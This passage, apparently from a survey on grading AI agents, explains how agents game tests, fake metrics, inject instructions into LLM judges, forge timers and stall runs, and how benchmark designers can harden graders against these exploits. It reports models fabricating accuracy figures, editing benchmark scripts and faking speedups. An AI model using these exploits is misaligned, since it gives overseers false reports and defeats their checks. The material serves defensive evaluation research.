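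Together, these steps counter lookup tables even if the agent knows about them, because it still cannot predict the inputs. The set of possible inputs must be large, though, since an agent could store the answers to all of them if there were only a few hundred.

Fresh inputs catch a wrong program only with some probability. If the program gives the right result on a share *p* of the inputs the generator can produce, and the grader draws *m* inputs independently and requires a correct result on all of them, the program passes with probability *p*<sup>*m*</sup>. A few inputs are enough to catch a lookup table that covers almost none of the possible inputs, because its *p* is close to 0, but a program that is right on almost all inputs is much harder to catch.

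| Share of inputs handled correctly (*p*) | Chance of passing 20 inputs | Chance of passing 50 inputs | Inputs needed for a chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 2,995 |

Reducing the error rate tenfold takes about ten times as many inputs. This is practical for a script that runs in milliseconds, but not for a program that takes minutes to build and test.

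Training makes the problem worse because the agent gets many attempts. Suppose the agent submits eight programs for a task, each correct on 90% of inputs, and the grader tests each program on 20 fresh inputs. The chance that at least one program passes all 20 tests is about 65%.

Choosing better inputs can help more than adding more of them. Suppose the order script fails only when a customer has two refunds, and 1% of the generated files contain such a customer. The script then has a 61% chance of passing 50 files. If the task's author changes the generator so that half of the files contain such a customer, the script's chance of passing just ten files is 0.1%. But the author has to realise that double refunds matter, and knowing this doesn't help with a task about compressing files or proving theorems.

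EvilGenie's hidden test cases caught hard-coded solutions but missed some heuristic ones, though the sample was small. On the problems with sound tests, two hard-coded solutions passed all the visible cases, and the hidden cases rejected both. Six of Claude's heuristic solutions also passed the visible cases, and three of those passed the hidden ones too. Gabor and colleagues attribute this to a poor selection of test cases. Having at most ten hidden cases per problem also makes it easier for a good heuristic to pass. If the cases were independent random draws, a program that is right on 90% of inputs would pass all ten about 35% of the time.

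The hidden cases also rejected four honest solutions. Each failed only one case because it was too slow or missed an unusual input, so a gap between visible and hidden results is weak evidence of cheating. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of programs that passed every visible check failed hidden ones. One web address validator failed on addresses with many nested subdomains, which the visible checks did not include.

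### When the tests leave out a requirement

The calculation also assumes that the generator can produce an input on which the program fails. If it cannot, *p* is 1 for that generator, and no number of draws will expose the error. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found an example in the DeepSWE task described earlier, in which agents add stepped slices to the ABS language. One submission passed the official tests but failed when a program assigned an array to a reversed slice of itself, because the code overwrote values it still needed to read. The official tests always assigned values from a separate array, so filling those arrays with random numbers would not have revealed the problem.

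In the same benchmark, a task about saving snapshots of running programs had a test that required one compressed snapshot to be smaller than another. One agent's code cut off the end of the compressed data, which made it impossible to decompress, but the test compared only the lengths. The agent wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to force the smaller size, so this was a deliberate exploit, whereas the slicing error may have been an oversight.

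Yao and colleagues describe the underlying problem with three sets of behaviour. The smallest contains what the tests check, the next what the instructions require, and the largest everything the reference solution (the benchmark's own correct answer) does, including incidental choices that the instructions leave open. Passing the tests shows only that a submission is right within the smallest set, so errors in behaviour that the instructions require but the tests don't check go unnoticed. A grader has full semantic adequacy only if the tests check everything the instructions require.

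The gap between passing the tests and meeting the task's requirements can be large even in carefully built benchmarks. Yao and colleagues found that 1,545 of 4,487 passing submissions (34.4%) from five coding benchmarks violated a requirement of the task. The submissions came from models that included versions of Claude Opus, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Counting the violations as failures lowered the success rate across all submissions from 50.6% to 33.2%. These figures combine deliberate exploits with honest omissions, so they measure how much the tests miss, not how often agents cheat.

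Zhao and colleagues studied whether the parts of a program work together, a requirement that tests often omit. In their 30 tasks, agents build large programs such as databases and operating-system kernels. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or group the results, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The instructions require the features to work in combination, so a complete program should pass both sets of tests.

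Every model that Zhao and colleagues tested scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap between the two was 43 to 48 percentage points. The largest gaps grew with task size, from 21 points among tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines to 100 points among those with more than 25,000. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more steps to improve their programs didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

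Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap, but that name is too strong, because the gap includes genuine attempts whose parts interact badly as well as programs like the compiler that memorised its test inputs. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is consistent with either reward hacking or badly interacting parts. The results do show that random variations on the visible tests would not have been enough, since many of these programs handled individual features well and failed only on combinations.

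Restricting the agent's access cannot make a test semantically adequate, because it doesn't add the requirements that the test omits. In a Terminal-Bench task that Houlamy and colleagues converted to SplitBench, the agent had to count the tokens (units of text) in a dataset and write the number to a file. The original test checked only that the expected number appeared somewhere in the file. One attacking agent submitted a file that contained every number below ten million. The file passed, even though the agent had no access to the expected number and didn't tamper with the grader. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that none of the isolation measures they compared improved semantic adequacy.

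Some tasks require a program to work in a particular way, which its outputs may not show. Houlamy and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to repair a sorting function and instead appends a new one that replaces it. The results are correct, so a grader that checks only outputs accepts them. The task designer has to decide whether the method matters and, if it does, can add a check on the source code.

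### Partial remedies for weak tests

Task authors can narrow the gap between the tests and the instructions in several ways. Each depends on what the task requires, so no framework can provide a single version that works for every task.

Property-based tests check general facts about the output instead of comparing it with a stored answer. They work well with fresh inputs because they may not need a full reference solution. In the order task, changing the sequence of the orders should leave every total the same, and the totals should add up to all sales minus all refunds. An incomplete set of properties can be exploited, as GenProg's empty list shows. A second property, that the output must contain the same items as the input, would have rejected the empty list. That property suits sorting but would be wrong for a task that removes duplicates, so authors have to choose properties for each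 task.

A reference implementation gives the grader a correct result for any fresh input, but someone has to write one for each task and decide which differences from it count as errors. Yao and colleagues cite PatchDiff, an earlier system that looked for differences in behaviour between agents' patches and reference patches. Reviewers could confirm that the agent's patch was wrong in only 28.6% of the differing cases they examined. Many tasks have several correct answers, and a grader that accepts only one is the kind of faulty test that encouraged hard-coding in EvilGenie.

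To grade the nine faulty EvilGenie problems more fairly, Gomez had Claude Fable 5 write a separate checker for each. A second model, GLM-5.2, derived the rules again from the problem statements alone. Across 424 disputed runs, there were no genuine differences between the rules in the two sets of checkers. This is promising for short contest problems with precise statements, but a request to improve a large software project rarely defines a correct answer so clearly.

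Authors can also write tests against wrong solutions. *SWE-ABS* (2026) does this for SWE-bench in two stages. It first adds tests for code that the reference patch affects but the existing tests never run. It then generates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and writes new tests to reject them. For the order task, a wrong patch might subtract only a customer's first refund, so a new test would include two refunds. The procedure stays the same, but it has to run again for each task because the plausible mistakes differ.

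*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. Stronger tests can also reject correct work. Before that evaluation, SWE-ABS's developers checked all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, found 53 with new tests tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests. Because 53 is a count of tasks, it does not show how many correct patches the tests would have rejected.

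Coding agents are fairly good at writing such tests. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) compared tests written by a Claude-based agent with those from five other sources, including random generation and small changes to existing inputs. On 41 recent contest problems and 63 solutions with known logic errors, the agent's tests did best at every number of inputs. The study excluded seven problems because they had several valid answers or needed a special grader, and fair tests are hardest to write for problems like these.

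TestJack, a system by Yao and colleagues, goes further by writing tests after seeing each submission. One model divides the instructions into requirements, looks for any that the submission may violate, and writes a test for each suspected error. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes and the submission fails. A second model then compares the test with the instructions, without using the reference solution to interpret them, and rejects any test that checks for more than the instructions require. Each confirmed error comes with a test that others can rerun.

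The reference solution filters out tests with wrong expectations, and the comparison with the instructions filters out tests that merely require a copy of the reference. However, if the reference solution contains an error, TestJack would discard a correct test that exposed it. Examining every submission is also expensive. A cheaper version examines a random sample and reuses the resulting tests on other submissions to the same task, though the tests can't be reused across tasks. On three of the five benchmarks, this version found 72.4% of the errors at 15.4% of the cost.

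The last option is for a model or a person to review the solution itself. On EvilGenie's problems with sound tests, GPT-5 flagged one legitimate solution by mistake and missed no known exploits or heuristic solutions. But there were only 12 confirmed cases, and Gabor and colleagues didn't read every solution the model considered legitimate. Larger programs are harder to review. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude models detected 86% to 89% of cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from using outdated option names, but a faulty test required the old names to take priority. The model followed the test and described its choice as backward compatibility, and the reviewing model accepted the explanation.

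Human review can also miss weak tests. According to Yao and colleagues, 93 professional developers screened the tasks that became SWE-bench Verified, yet SWE-ABS later rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The developers reviewed the tasks and tests before these agents had submitted anything, so they had to predict which mistakes the tests would need to catch.

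## Malformed outputs and fabricated steps that a checker accepts

Some graders decide whether the agent did the task by reading a file, without running the agent's work. For example, a variant of the order task might require a report of each customer's total instead of a repaired script. An agent can exploit such a grader by writing text that the grader parses too leniently, or by inventing evidence of steps it never took.

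### Outputs that satisfy a shallow check

Agents often submit reports in JSON, which stores values under named fields. A schema lists the fields a file must have and the type of each value. If the schema for the order report requires only a list with at least one name and one number, a report with a single invented customer passes. Thaman gives a similar example, reconstructed from patterns that recurred across runs. The agent has to report the main themes in a 2.3-gigabyte customer-support dataset. The schema requires at least one theme but sets no minimum for the number of messages or the length of the summary, so the agent submits one vague entry without reading the data.

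Missing and duplicate fields cause trouble when their meaning is undefined. Suppose the order report should list any discrepancies, and the grader treats a missing list as an empty one. An agent that never looked for discrepancies then gets the same result as one that looked and found none. If a field appears twice, some JSON parsers keep the first value and others keep the last, so one part of the grader could check one value while another part scores the other.

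Loose string matching accepts a response that contains the right answer alongside any number of wrong ones. Wang and colleagues found that for many tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the grader only checked whether the agent's answer contained the expected text. A fixed answer listing the numbers up to 999, "yes" and "no" could pass many of these tasks without the agent opening a web page. The file of every number below ten million passed a Terminal-Bench task because of the same weakness.

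Wang and colleagues recommend near-exact matching for short answers, explicit rules for commas, currencies and units, and testing the matching code with answers it should reject. They also suggest running a null agent, which returns an empty response to every task. Any task on which it scores above zero has a flaw. This test takes little effort and works on any benchmark, but it would miss the WebArena flaw, because an empty answer doesn't contain the expected text.

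A file can also pass the format check and then break the scoring calculation. In the MLE-bench flaw described earlier, the submission has the right columns, but they hold values that the competition's scoring formula can't handle. Every competition's formula runs inside the same code, so one kind of malformed file affects the whole benchmark.

### One strict format, read only as data

The design fix for ambiguous files is to accept only one format, as SplitBench does with the JSON replies it gets from submitted code. Its schema also limits what each field can contain, and SplitBench checks replies against its own copy of the schema, which the submitted code can't change.

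For the order report, a strict format would require exactly one entry per customer, with an amount in a fixed notation and range, and no other fields. The grader would reject a report with a missing or duplicate field instead of repairing it, because any repair involves a guess that the agent could exploit. This removes ambiguous readings. However, someone still has to write a schema for each task, and strict parsing helps little if the schema is too loose. An honest agent can also fail because of a formatting mistake, so the instructions need to state the format exactly.

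The parser must also treat the file as data. Wang and colleagues advise benchmark designers never to run an agent's text as code, and to use parsers that can only produce values. SplitBench follows this rule for submitted data files, such as the answer to the chess task. This blocks exploits that use file formats that run code when opened, such as the pickle files described earlier. If a task needs such a file, the grader can open it in an untrusted container and judge the results elsewhere.

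The grader must also match each reply to its test case. If submitted code labeled its own replies, it could present the answer to an easy case as the answer to a hard one. SplitBench therefore starts a container for each case, reads the reply directly from that container, and attaches the label itself. The label doesn't show how the code arrived at the values.

What Houlamy and colleagues call malicious evidence can target the parser itself. The memory bug mentioned earlier is an example they found in their own work. The Oracle ran outside the submission's container and never executed submitted code, but a single huge number in a reply could still have harmed it.

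Houlamy and colleagues put every Oracle under a memory limit rather than limiting only that one number, so the fix also covers similar bugs that nobody has found. If a reply makes an Oracle crash, hang or reserve too much memory, the submission fails that case and the rest of the machine is unaffected. Programming contests face related attacks, in which submissions fill the disk or produce huge files during compilation.

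SplitBench takes the same precaution with the container that collects the agent's changed files. Because this container reads files that the agent controls, Houlamy and colleagues assume that the agent may have taken it over. The container has no network access, and SplitBench checks everything it returns before making the final list of files. These precautions limit the damage from a faulty parser, but they don't stop it from misreading a small, well-formed value.

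The benchmarks that stayed secure after Wang and colleagues patched them all had structured parsing, strong isolation and deterministic scoring. Since these three features occurred together, the comparison doesn't show how much parsing contributed.

### Invented results in a valid format

A correctly formatted output can still have false content. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to build a machine-learning model in five steps: prepare the data, select features, split the data, train the model, and evaluate it. The automated checks required a model file and a report giving three standard measures of accuracy as decimal numbers.

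DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script and found that it never loaded the submitted model. It then made up accuracy figures that were plausible for the data and submitted them with an empty model file. The submission passed all the automated checks. Thaman identified the exploit by recomputing the results on hidden data. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero described its choice as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time.

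A better grader would recompute the accuracy by running the submitted model on hidden data. A stricter schema would not have caught the invented figures, because they had the right type and believable values. Rejecting empty model files would have blocked this submission, but an agent could supply an untrained model instead.

It may be enough for the grader to recompute the final result if the earlier steps matter only as a means to it. If the task also requires the intermediate files, the grader has to check those too. Otherwise, an agent can skip a step that takes a lot of time or compute and invent its output.

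### Tying each step to the one before

Thaman's log-analysis tasks show how to connect the steps. In the first step, the agent finds the time window in which a service behaved abnormally. In the second, it lists the requests that meet certain conditions, and the grader checks that they fall within that window. In the third, it matches those requests to records in other files, and the grader checks that every request has a correct record.

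The grader enforces these connections by recomputing hashes. A hash is a digest of a file's contents that changes if the file changes even slightly. The grader works out what an earlier step should have produced, hashes that result, and compares it with the hash of the agent's file, so a forged file with the right fields but the wrong contents fails.

A hash check works only if the grader calculates the expected hash independently. If the agent supplied the hashes, a match would show only that its files had not changed between steps, and forged files could pass. Even a correct hash doesn't show that the agent calculated the file's contents, since a copy of the correct file has the same hash.

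Hashes are also too strict for some steps. Two correct lists in different orders have different hashes, so the grader must convert both to a standard form before hashing them. When correct results can differ slightly, as with some numerical calculations, the grader has to compare them within a tolerance instead.

Another of Thaman's measures is to place a random token in each task instance and require it to pass through every intermediate file. Files saved from an earlier instance contain the wrong token, so an agent can't reuse them unchanged. But an agent that can read the token can copy it into an invented file. The token shows that someone prepared or updated the file for this instance, but not whether they did the required work.

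Step verification requires evidence that the agent carried out a step. Thaman lists several forms, including a check that the agent ran a specified kind of command, a log from a tool that the agent can't alter, and a token that it can't forge. A record of a command shows that the agent ran it, but the agent may have ignored the output and submitted something else.

Thaman doesn't specify how to make the unforgeable token. A trusted tool could issue it after the step, using a secret key kept outside the agent's container. The tool would have to calculate the token from the step's actual input and output. Otherwise, the agent could run the tool on a trivial example and attach the resulting token to a forged file. A token tied to both files would prove that the tool had processed them, though the tool could still be checking the wrong thing.

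Random tokens and step verification both reduced exploits in Thaman's benchmark. Both methods apply to many tasks, but each task's author still has to decide which steps matter and what a correct intermediate result looks like.

### Language models as graders

Some work, such as a written summary or a long series of actions on a website, is hard to check with a program, so developers often have a language model grade it. This is known as LLM-as-a-judge. The model receives the task, the submission and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a verdict.

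A language model that grades submissions receives its instructions and the submission as text, so it may treat part of the submission as an instruction. A strict parser is built to keep the two separate. In WebArena, the grader inserted the agent's answer unchanged into the grading model's prompt, without marking where the answer began or ended. An answer written to look like grading guidance could therefore change the verdict, and a single verdict decided the result for tasks graded this way.

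*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports such attacks, known as prompt injection, on five grading models. The simplest was a command to the model to ignore its instructions and output a score. An adaptive attack, which searches for wording that works, was the most effective against four of the five models and succeeded in up to 73.8% of attempts. That figure is the highest for a deliberate attack, so it doesn't show how often agents would influence a grading model in ordinary work. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an earlier attack, JudgeDeceiver, which also finds effective text by automatic optimisation.

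A submission may fool a grading model without giving it any instructions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The model in training had stopped solving problems and was submitting short openings such as "Solution", which the grading model, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting as correct even though it had a reference answer to compare them with.

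The researchers then tested ten empty responses on a range of grading models. The responses included a blank space, punctuation marks and phrases that usually introduce a solution. The table shows how often some of the models accepted them on questions from many subjects.

| Grading model | Average for the ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
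| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones. But Qwen2.5-72B was far easier to deceive than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, so a larger grading model is not a reliable defence.

To make the last model in the table, Zhao, Liu and colleagues took 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong answers. They added the fragments to 160,000 ordinary training examples and made sure none matched the ten test responses. The retrained model still agreed closely with human graders on real answers.

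Even after retraining, Master-RM-7B accepted a lone colon 2.9% of the time on a second set of questions, and a larger version accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time. The training targeted only empty openings, so it does not guarantee protection against inserted instructions or false claims. Two other common measures, asking the grading model to reason step by step and taking a majority vote, were unreliable and sometimes made the problem worse. Removing the question from the grading prompt helped considerably.

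### False claims of progress

Agents that take a series of actions usually write down their reasoning, and some grading models read it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests whether changing this text alone can change a verdict. The researchers took 800 recorded runs on web tasks and rewrote the agent's reasoning, leaving its actions and the screenshots unchanged. In one run, the agent had to select 30 March as a check-in date but clicked 31 March. When the researchers rewrote its reasoning to say that the website had confirmed the correct date, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict from failure to success.

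Across the nine grading models, invented progress had the largest effect. It raised the false positive rate (the share of failed runs that a model passes) by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Merely making the reasoning sound more confident typically raised the rate by 5 to 10 points. Models that graded the original runs about equally well differed in how easily the rewritten reasoning misled them, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness.

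Explicitly warning the grading model not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress but didn't remove it. The increase in false positives fell from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. For Pixtral-12B, it fell only from 36 to 32. Giving the grading model a list of requirements to check had less consistent effects. Greater resistance to invented progress often meant the model rejected more successful runs.

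Withholding the agent's reasoning from the grading model would remove this route, because the original and rewritten runs differed only in their reasoning and would look identical to the grading model. The agent could still make false claims in its final answer or in any file that the grading model reads.

### Defences for grading models

One common defence marks untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from the developer's instructions. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) reports that the developers of one such method reduced attack success from over 50% to below 2%. They warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. A new random marker for each run would be harder to imitate, but the model could still follow an instruction inside the marked text.

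Other defences try to detect inserted instructions, but they miss submissions that contain a false claim meant to mislead the model and no instruction. Such claims don't always work. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment in which planted comments stating that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

Results against known attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) studied agents instead of grading models and found that they became less resistant as the attacking model became stronger. In one comparison, an existing attack worked in two of 80 scenarios, and an attack that adapted to its target worked in six.

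None of these defences works against the whole class of attacks. Wang and colleagues recommend combining several of them, and suggest giving the grading model specific claims or actions to check instead of a full transcript. Where possible, the grading system should compare the grading model's verdict with a rule-based check. If the expected answer is a number, for example, a program can usually check it directly without a language model.

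Designers can also limit what a deceived model can do. In BenchShield, Zheng and colleagues let each reviewing model return only a fixed-format label, which can flag a run but can't change the recorded events. Houlamy and colleagues similarly argue that a model's review of a transcript should inform a person's decision and not change the score automatically, because the agent wrote the transcript. These limits protect a score that comes from another source. But when the task is to write a summary and a language model provides the only score, that model has to read text that may have been written to influence it.

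## Manipulating timers, resource limits and failures

Some tasks reward speed or low memory use as well as a correct result. A harder version of the order task might require the script to total a year of orders within ten seconds and 500 megabytes of memory. The grader then needs a clock, a way to enforce the limits, and a rule for scripts that crash or never finish. An agent can falsify the time, loosen a limit, or cause a failure that the grader counts as success.

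### False speedups on KernelBench

Many of the documented timing exploits come from KernelBench, a benchmark in which a model rewrites a computation to run faster on a graphics processor (GPU). The grader compares the submission's output with that of a reference program and times both programs. The reward is the speedup, the reference's time divided by the submission's.

The simplest exploit replaces the grader's clock. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the grader gets the time from an ordinary Python function, which submitted code can replace with one that always returns zero. A program that is no faster than before then appears infinitely faster. According to Thaman, METR has also reported that o3 exploited time measurements.

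A submission can also move its work out of the timed interval without altering the clock. A GPU receives work through queues called streams, and the main program can continue before that work has finished. KernelBench's timer measured only the default stream. Li, Wang and colleagues (*CUDA-L1*, 2025) discovered this weakness while using reinforcement learning to train a model on KernelBench. The model's programs created additional streams, and the grader reported an 18-fold speedup although the computation was no faster. Zhong, Segal and colleagues report that 82 of 250 runs were affected.

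They also collected 15 KernelBench exploits from public reports, 11 of which attack how the grader measures time or checks results. The table shows six of the 11, plus one that their own attacking agent found.

| Exploit | Why the speedup is false | Design change |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced timer | The clock returns an invented time | Keep the clock in a process that the submission cannot change |
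| Work on another stream | The timer watches only one stream | Wait for every stream before stopping the clock |
| Work in a background thread or process | The main program returns before the work is done | Time the whole run |
| Deferred computation | The program computes the result only when the untimed check reads it | Require a finished result before stopping the clock |
| Cached result | Repeated trials use the same inputs | Use fresh inputs and check the output of each timed run |
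| Smaller problem | The submission changes the data size or the number of repetitions | Let the grader set the size of the problem |
| Slowed reference | The speedup is a ratio, so a slower reference also raises it | Run the reference in its own process |

The last exploit came from an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash that could read the grader's code. Its submission found the reference program in memory and made it do useless work before each timed run, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862x. None of the 49 attempts without access to the grader's code used this method.

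A submission can also disadvantage the reference by changing a setting they share. One GPU setting permits faster but less exact multiplication, and some submissions switch it on for their own run and off before the reference runs. Zhong, Segal and colleagues report this pattern in at least nine of ten results they sampled from the public archive of CUDA-Agent, another system trained to write GPU programs.

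*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later benchmark of GPU programs, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for such exploits. Of these submissions, 134 replaced timing functions, 100 hid work on other streams, and 67 replayed cached results. The benchmark's checks include a language model that reads the code, so the counts depend partly on that model's judgement.

The largest group, with 259 submissions, computed at lower numerical precision than the task called for and converted the result back. The measured time is real, but the program did easier work. Whether this is an exploit depends on how much precision the task requires. Zhong, Segal and colleagues consider some of these submissions arguably legitimate, so they raised their threshold for a successful attack from a 10-fold to a 12-fold speedup to exclude them.

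### Protecting the clock and checking the timed result

Zhong, Segal and colleagues suggest two ways to protect the timer. The grader can check that nobody has altered it, or run it in a separate process that the agent can't modify. The check is closer to a patch because it covers only the functions someone has thought to inspect, while a separate process also protects the timer from methods nobody has anticipated. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests agent-written programs for AI chips, protects its timing code while installing and running a submission, and rejects any run whose timing can no longer be trusted.

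A protected clock still gives a false time if it stops too early. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) places the submitted program inside a real AI framework and times the whole run, including work on any thread, stream or process. Later computations use the program's outputs thousands of times under changing conditions, so a cached or unfinished result soon causes the AI model's answers to be wrong and the submission to fail.

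This design counters hidden work and caching without targeting any particular exploit, but it makes genuine improvements harder to measure. If the submitted program takes 5% of the whole run, doubling its speed shortens the run by only 2.5%, which ordinary variation between runs could hide.

KernelBench checks correctness and speed separately, so a submission can compute the right result during the check and replay it during the timed runs. To prevent this, the grader can use new inputs for each timed run, keep the output, and check it after stopping the clock. This requires extra computation and memory, but it doesn't add to the measured time.

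The order in which the grader runs the two programs creates another problem. *Kevin* (2025), on training a model to write GPU programs, describes a bug in KernelBench, which ran the reference immediately before the submission. The submission could reuse the memory holding the reference's output and pass after computing only part of the result. Running the submission first would stop this, but the submission could then overwrite the inputs so that the reference computes the same wrong result. Running each program in a separate process with its own copy of the inputs prevents both exploits. It also keeps the submission from finding the reference in memory and slowing it down.

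Such defences can reject honest work. Zhong, Segal and colleagues describe one that ran each timed attempt in a new thread to expose background work. This broke some honest programs that set up their own link to a mathematics library, because the link works only in the thread that created it. In one version of the grader, only 22% of Claude Opus 4.7's honest submissions passed, compared with 90% without any defences. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate in that version was 94%, mainly because its programs used such a link less often than Claude's. *CANN Bench* likewise restricts submissions that use several streams instead of ranking them fully, although an honest program may use them to do work in parallel.

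### Why speed is harder to protect than correctness

In the slicing task from DeepSWE, the Oracle can check that a reply is `"ace"` after SplitBench has destroyed the container that produced it. The grader can't determine a program's running time from its output, so it has to measure the time while the code is running, and the code may control the clock.

A running time is also easier to fake than a return value that is hard to guess. Code usually has to do the work to return such a value, but it can report any running time. Houlamy and colleagues therefore excluded the four speed-target tasks mentioned earlier.

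An outside clock solves part of the problem. For the order task, the grader could measure the time between releasing a new order file and receiving the correct totals. If the orders are unpredictable, the script can't compute the totals before it receives the file, so a correct reply within ten seconds shows that the script met the deadline.

However, this interval also includes the time taken to start the script and send the reply, and it varies with whatever else the machine is doing. It is precise enough for a generous deadline but not for deciding whether one GPU program is 5% faster than another. Subtracting the overhead would require time measurements from inside the container, which the submitted code could forge.

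### Measurements that the agent reports itself

Some graders rely on the agent's own figures. In one DeepSWE task, a program had to stay within a memory limit by moving data to disk. The tests checked a line of statistics the program printed about itself and whether a file of moved data existed. Houlamy and colleagues report that an attacking agent left memory use unlimited, calculated a plausible line from the number of files and the limit, and created a dummy file. Measuring memory use from outside the program would have exposed this.

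In Thaman's performance tasks, only the grader's measurements count. The agent measures a program's normal speed, finds the slowest part, speeds it up, tests the program on difficult inputs, runs it under a memory limit, and reports its performance. The grader repeats the timings and checks the agent's figures only for consistency with its own.

Agents still tried to exploit these tasks. On the performance tasks, o3 used exploits in 14.5% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 15.8%, each model's highest rate across the four task groups. These rates include all kinds of exploits, not only false timings.

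In an example that Thaman reconstructed from recurring patterns, an agent had to make a matrix multiplication program four times faster. It edited the benchmark script to repeat the measurement twice instead of ten times and to add 50 milliseconds to the original program's time. The script reported a 5.1-fold speedup, nearly all of it due to the edits. These edits would not affect a grader that keeps its own copy of the script and the original timing.

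### Loosening a limit

An agent can also change the limit its program has to meet. Thaman saw o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero try to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially on harder versions. Those versions had tighter time and memory budgets, but also more data and more hidden checks, so the tighter budgets alone may not explain the behaviour.

This works when the agent can edit the limit. In the order task, the 500-megabyte limit might be in a settings file in the workspace, or in a script that starts the program. The agent could raise the number or remove the line that applies it. Shrinking the problem, as some KernelBench submissions did, has a similar effect, because the program does less work and so stays within the limit.

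The grader should therefore keep its own copy of the limit and the workload, and have the operating system or container software enforce the limit from outside. In Thaman's memory task, the grader runs the submitted program on a hidden workload under the memory limit, and the program must finish successfully, so editing a settings file in the workspace achieves nothing.

Enforcing a memory limit is easier than measuring speed precisely, because the operating system controls how much memory the container gets and can stop a program that exceeds the limit, whatever the program reports. Task authors still have to check which limits their framework applies. According to Houlamy and colleagues, Harbor's Rewardkit Worker limits only running time and output size, and leaves processor, memory and network restrictions to the container.

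A legitimate program can fail a strict limit if it exceeds the limit for a moment or runs on a slower machine during grading than the agent used. Task authors can reduce this risk by stating the limit in the instructions, grading on similar hardware and leaving a margin. The margin can be very large if the limit only has to stop programs that hang. Li and colleagues rejected a program for running too long only if it took more than 1,000 times as long as the reference.

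### Crashes, stalls and early exits

A program ends with an exit code, and by convention zero means success. If submitted code runs in the same process as the tests, it can exit with code zero before the tests finish. A grader that checks only the exit code then records a pass.

Exiting early can also hide a fault in the submitted program itself. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to repair a program that crashed. Passing depended on the exit code, the result of a memory-checking tool, and whether protected files were intact. Houlamy and colleagues found that an attacking agent passed by making the program exit before it reached the code that crashed.

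Other graders skip a check when something is missing or goes wrong. The attacking agents passed three more Terminal-Bench tasks in this way:

- One task asked for a filter that removes scripts from web pages. The tests ignored any page on which the filter reported an error, so the agent's filter refused every page that contained a script.
- Another asked for the results of a statistical calculation. The tests checked the values only if the result files existed, and the agent produced no result files.
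- A third asked the agent to recover the numbers inside a small neural network. The tests applied a condition to each row of the answer, and a single empty row met it.

An agent can also benefit from stalling if the grader excludes unfinished attempts from the score. Thaman reconstructs a case in which the agent had to fix 47 failing tests, and the grader marked any run longer than 120 seconds as incomplete and excluded it. The agent wrote a database connection that kept retrying for over 300 seconds, so the run counted as incomplete rather than failed.

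Excluding such runs can change a score considerably. Suppose an agent solves six of ten tasks and stalls on three of the others. Its success rate is 60% if stalls count as failures, but 86% (six of seven) if the grader drops them. In training, a dropped attempt also would not receive the negative advantage that an ordinary failure usually does.

Fail-open grading can also reward honest agents by accident. The five cases mentioned earlier, in which a benchmark's grader counted crashed tests as passed, all came from ordinary attempts at one DeepSWE task.

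The structural fix is to start the reward at zero and change it only after every expected result has arrived and passed its check. The Oracle for the slicing task does this. It fails a case if there is no reply, if the reply contains too few or too many results, or if a result has an unexpected type. The grader's author doesn't have to predict how a submission might break the grader, because anything other than the full set of correct results earns nothing.

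This rule does not fix a task's tests if they omit a necessary check. SplitBench fails closed, but the four Terminal-Bench attacks described above still passed it because the converted tasks kept the original conditions. Moving a fail-open test to another container does not fix it either. The test's author has to treat a missing file, an error or an empty answer as a failure in each test where it matters.

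### Whose failure it was

A strict fail-closed rule would also punish an agent when the grading machine breaks down. SplitBench avoids this by counting failures inside the submission's container against the submission but giving no verdict when the container software itself fails.

Both choices have drawbacks. The first can fail an honest program when the machine is unusually slow or a test happens to hang. Thaman was similarly strict, counting any run that crashed or exceeded 15 minutes as a failure and allowing no second attempt. The second choice leaves an honest agent without a result unless someone reruns the attempt.

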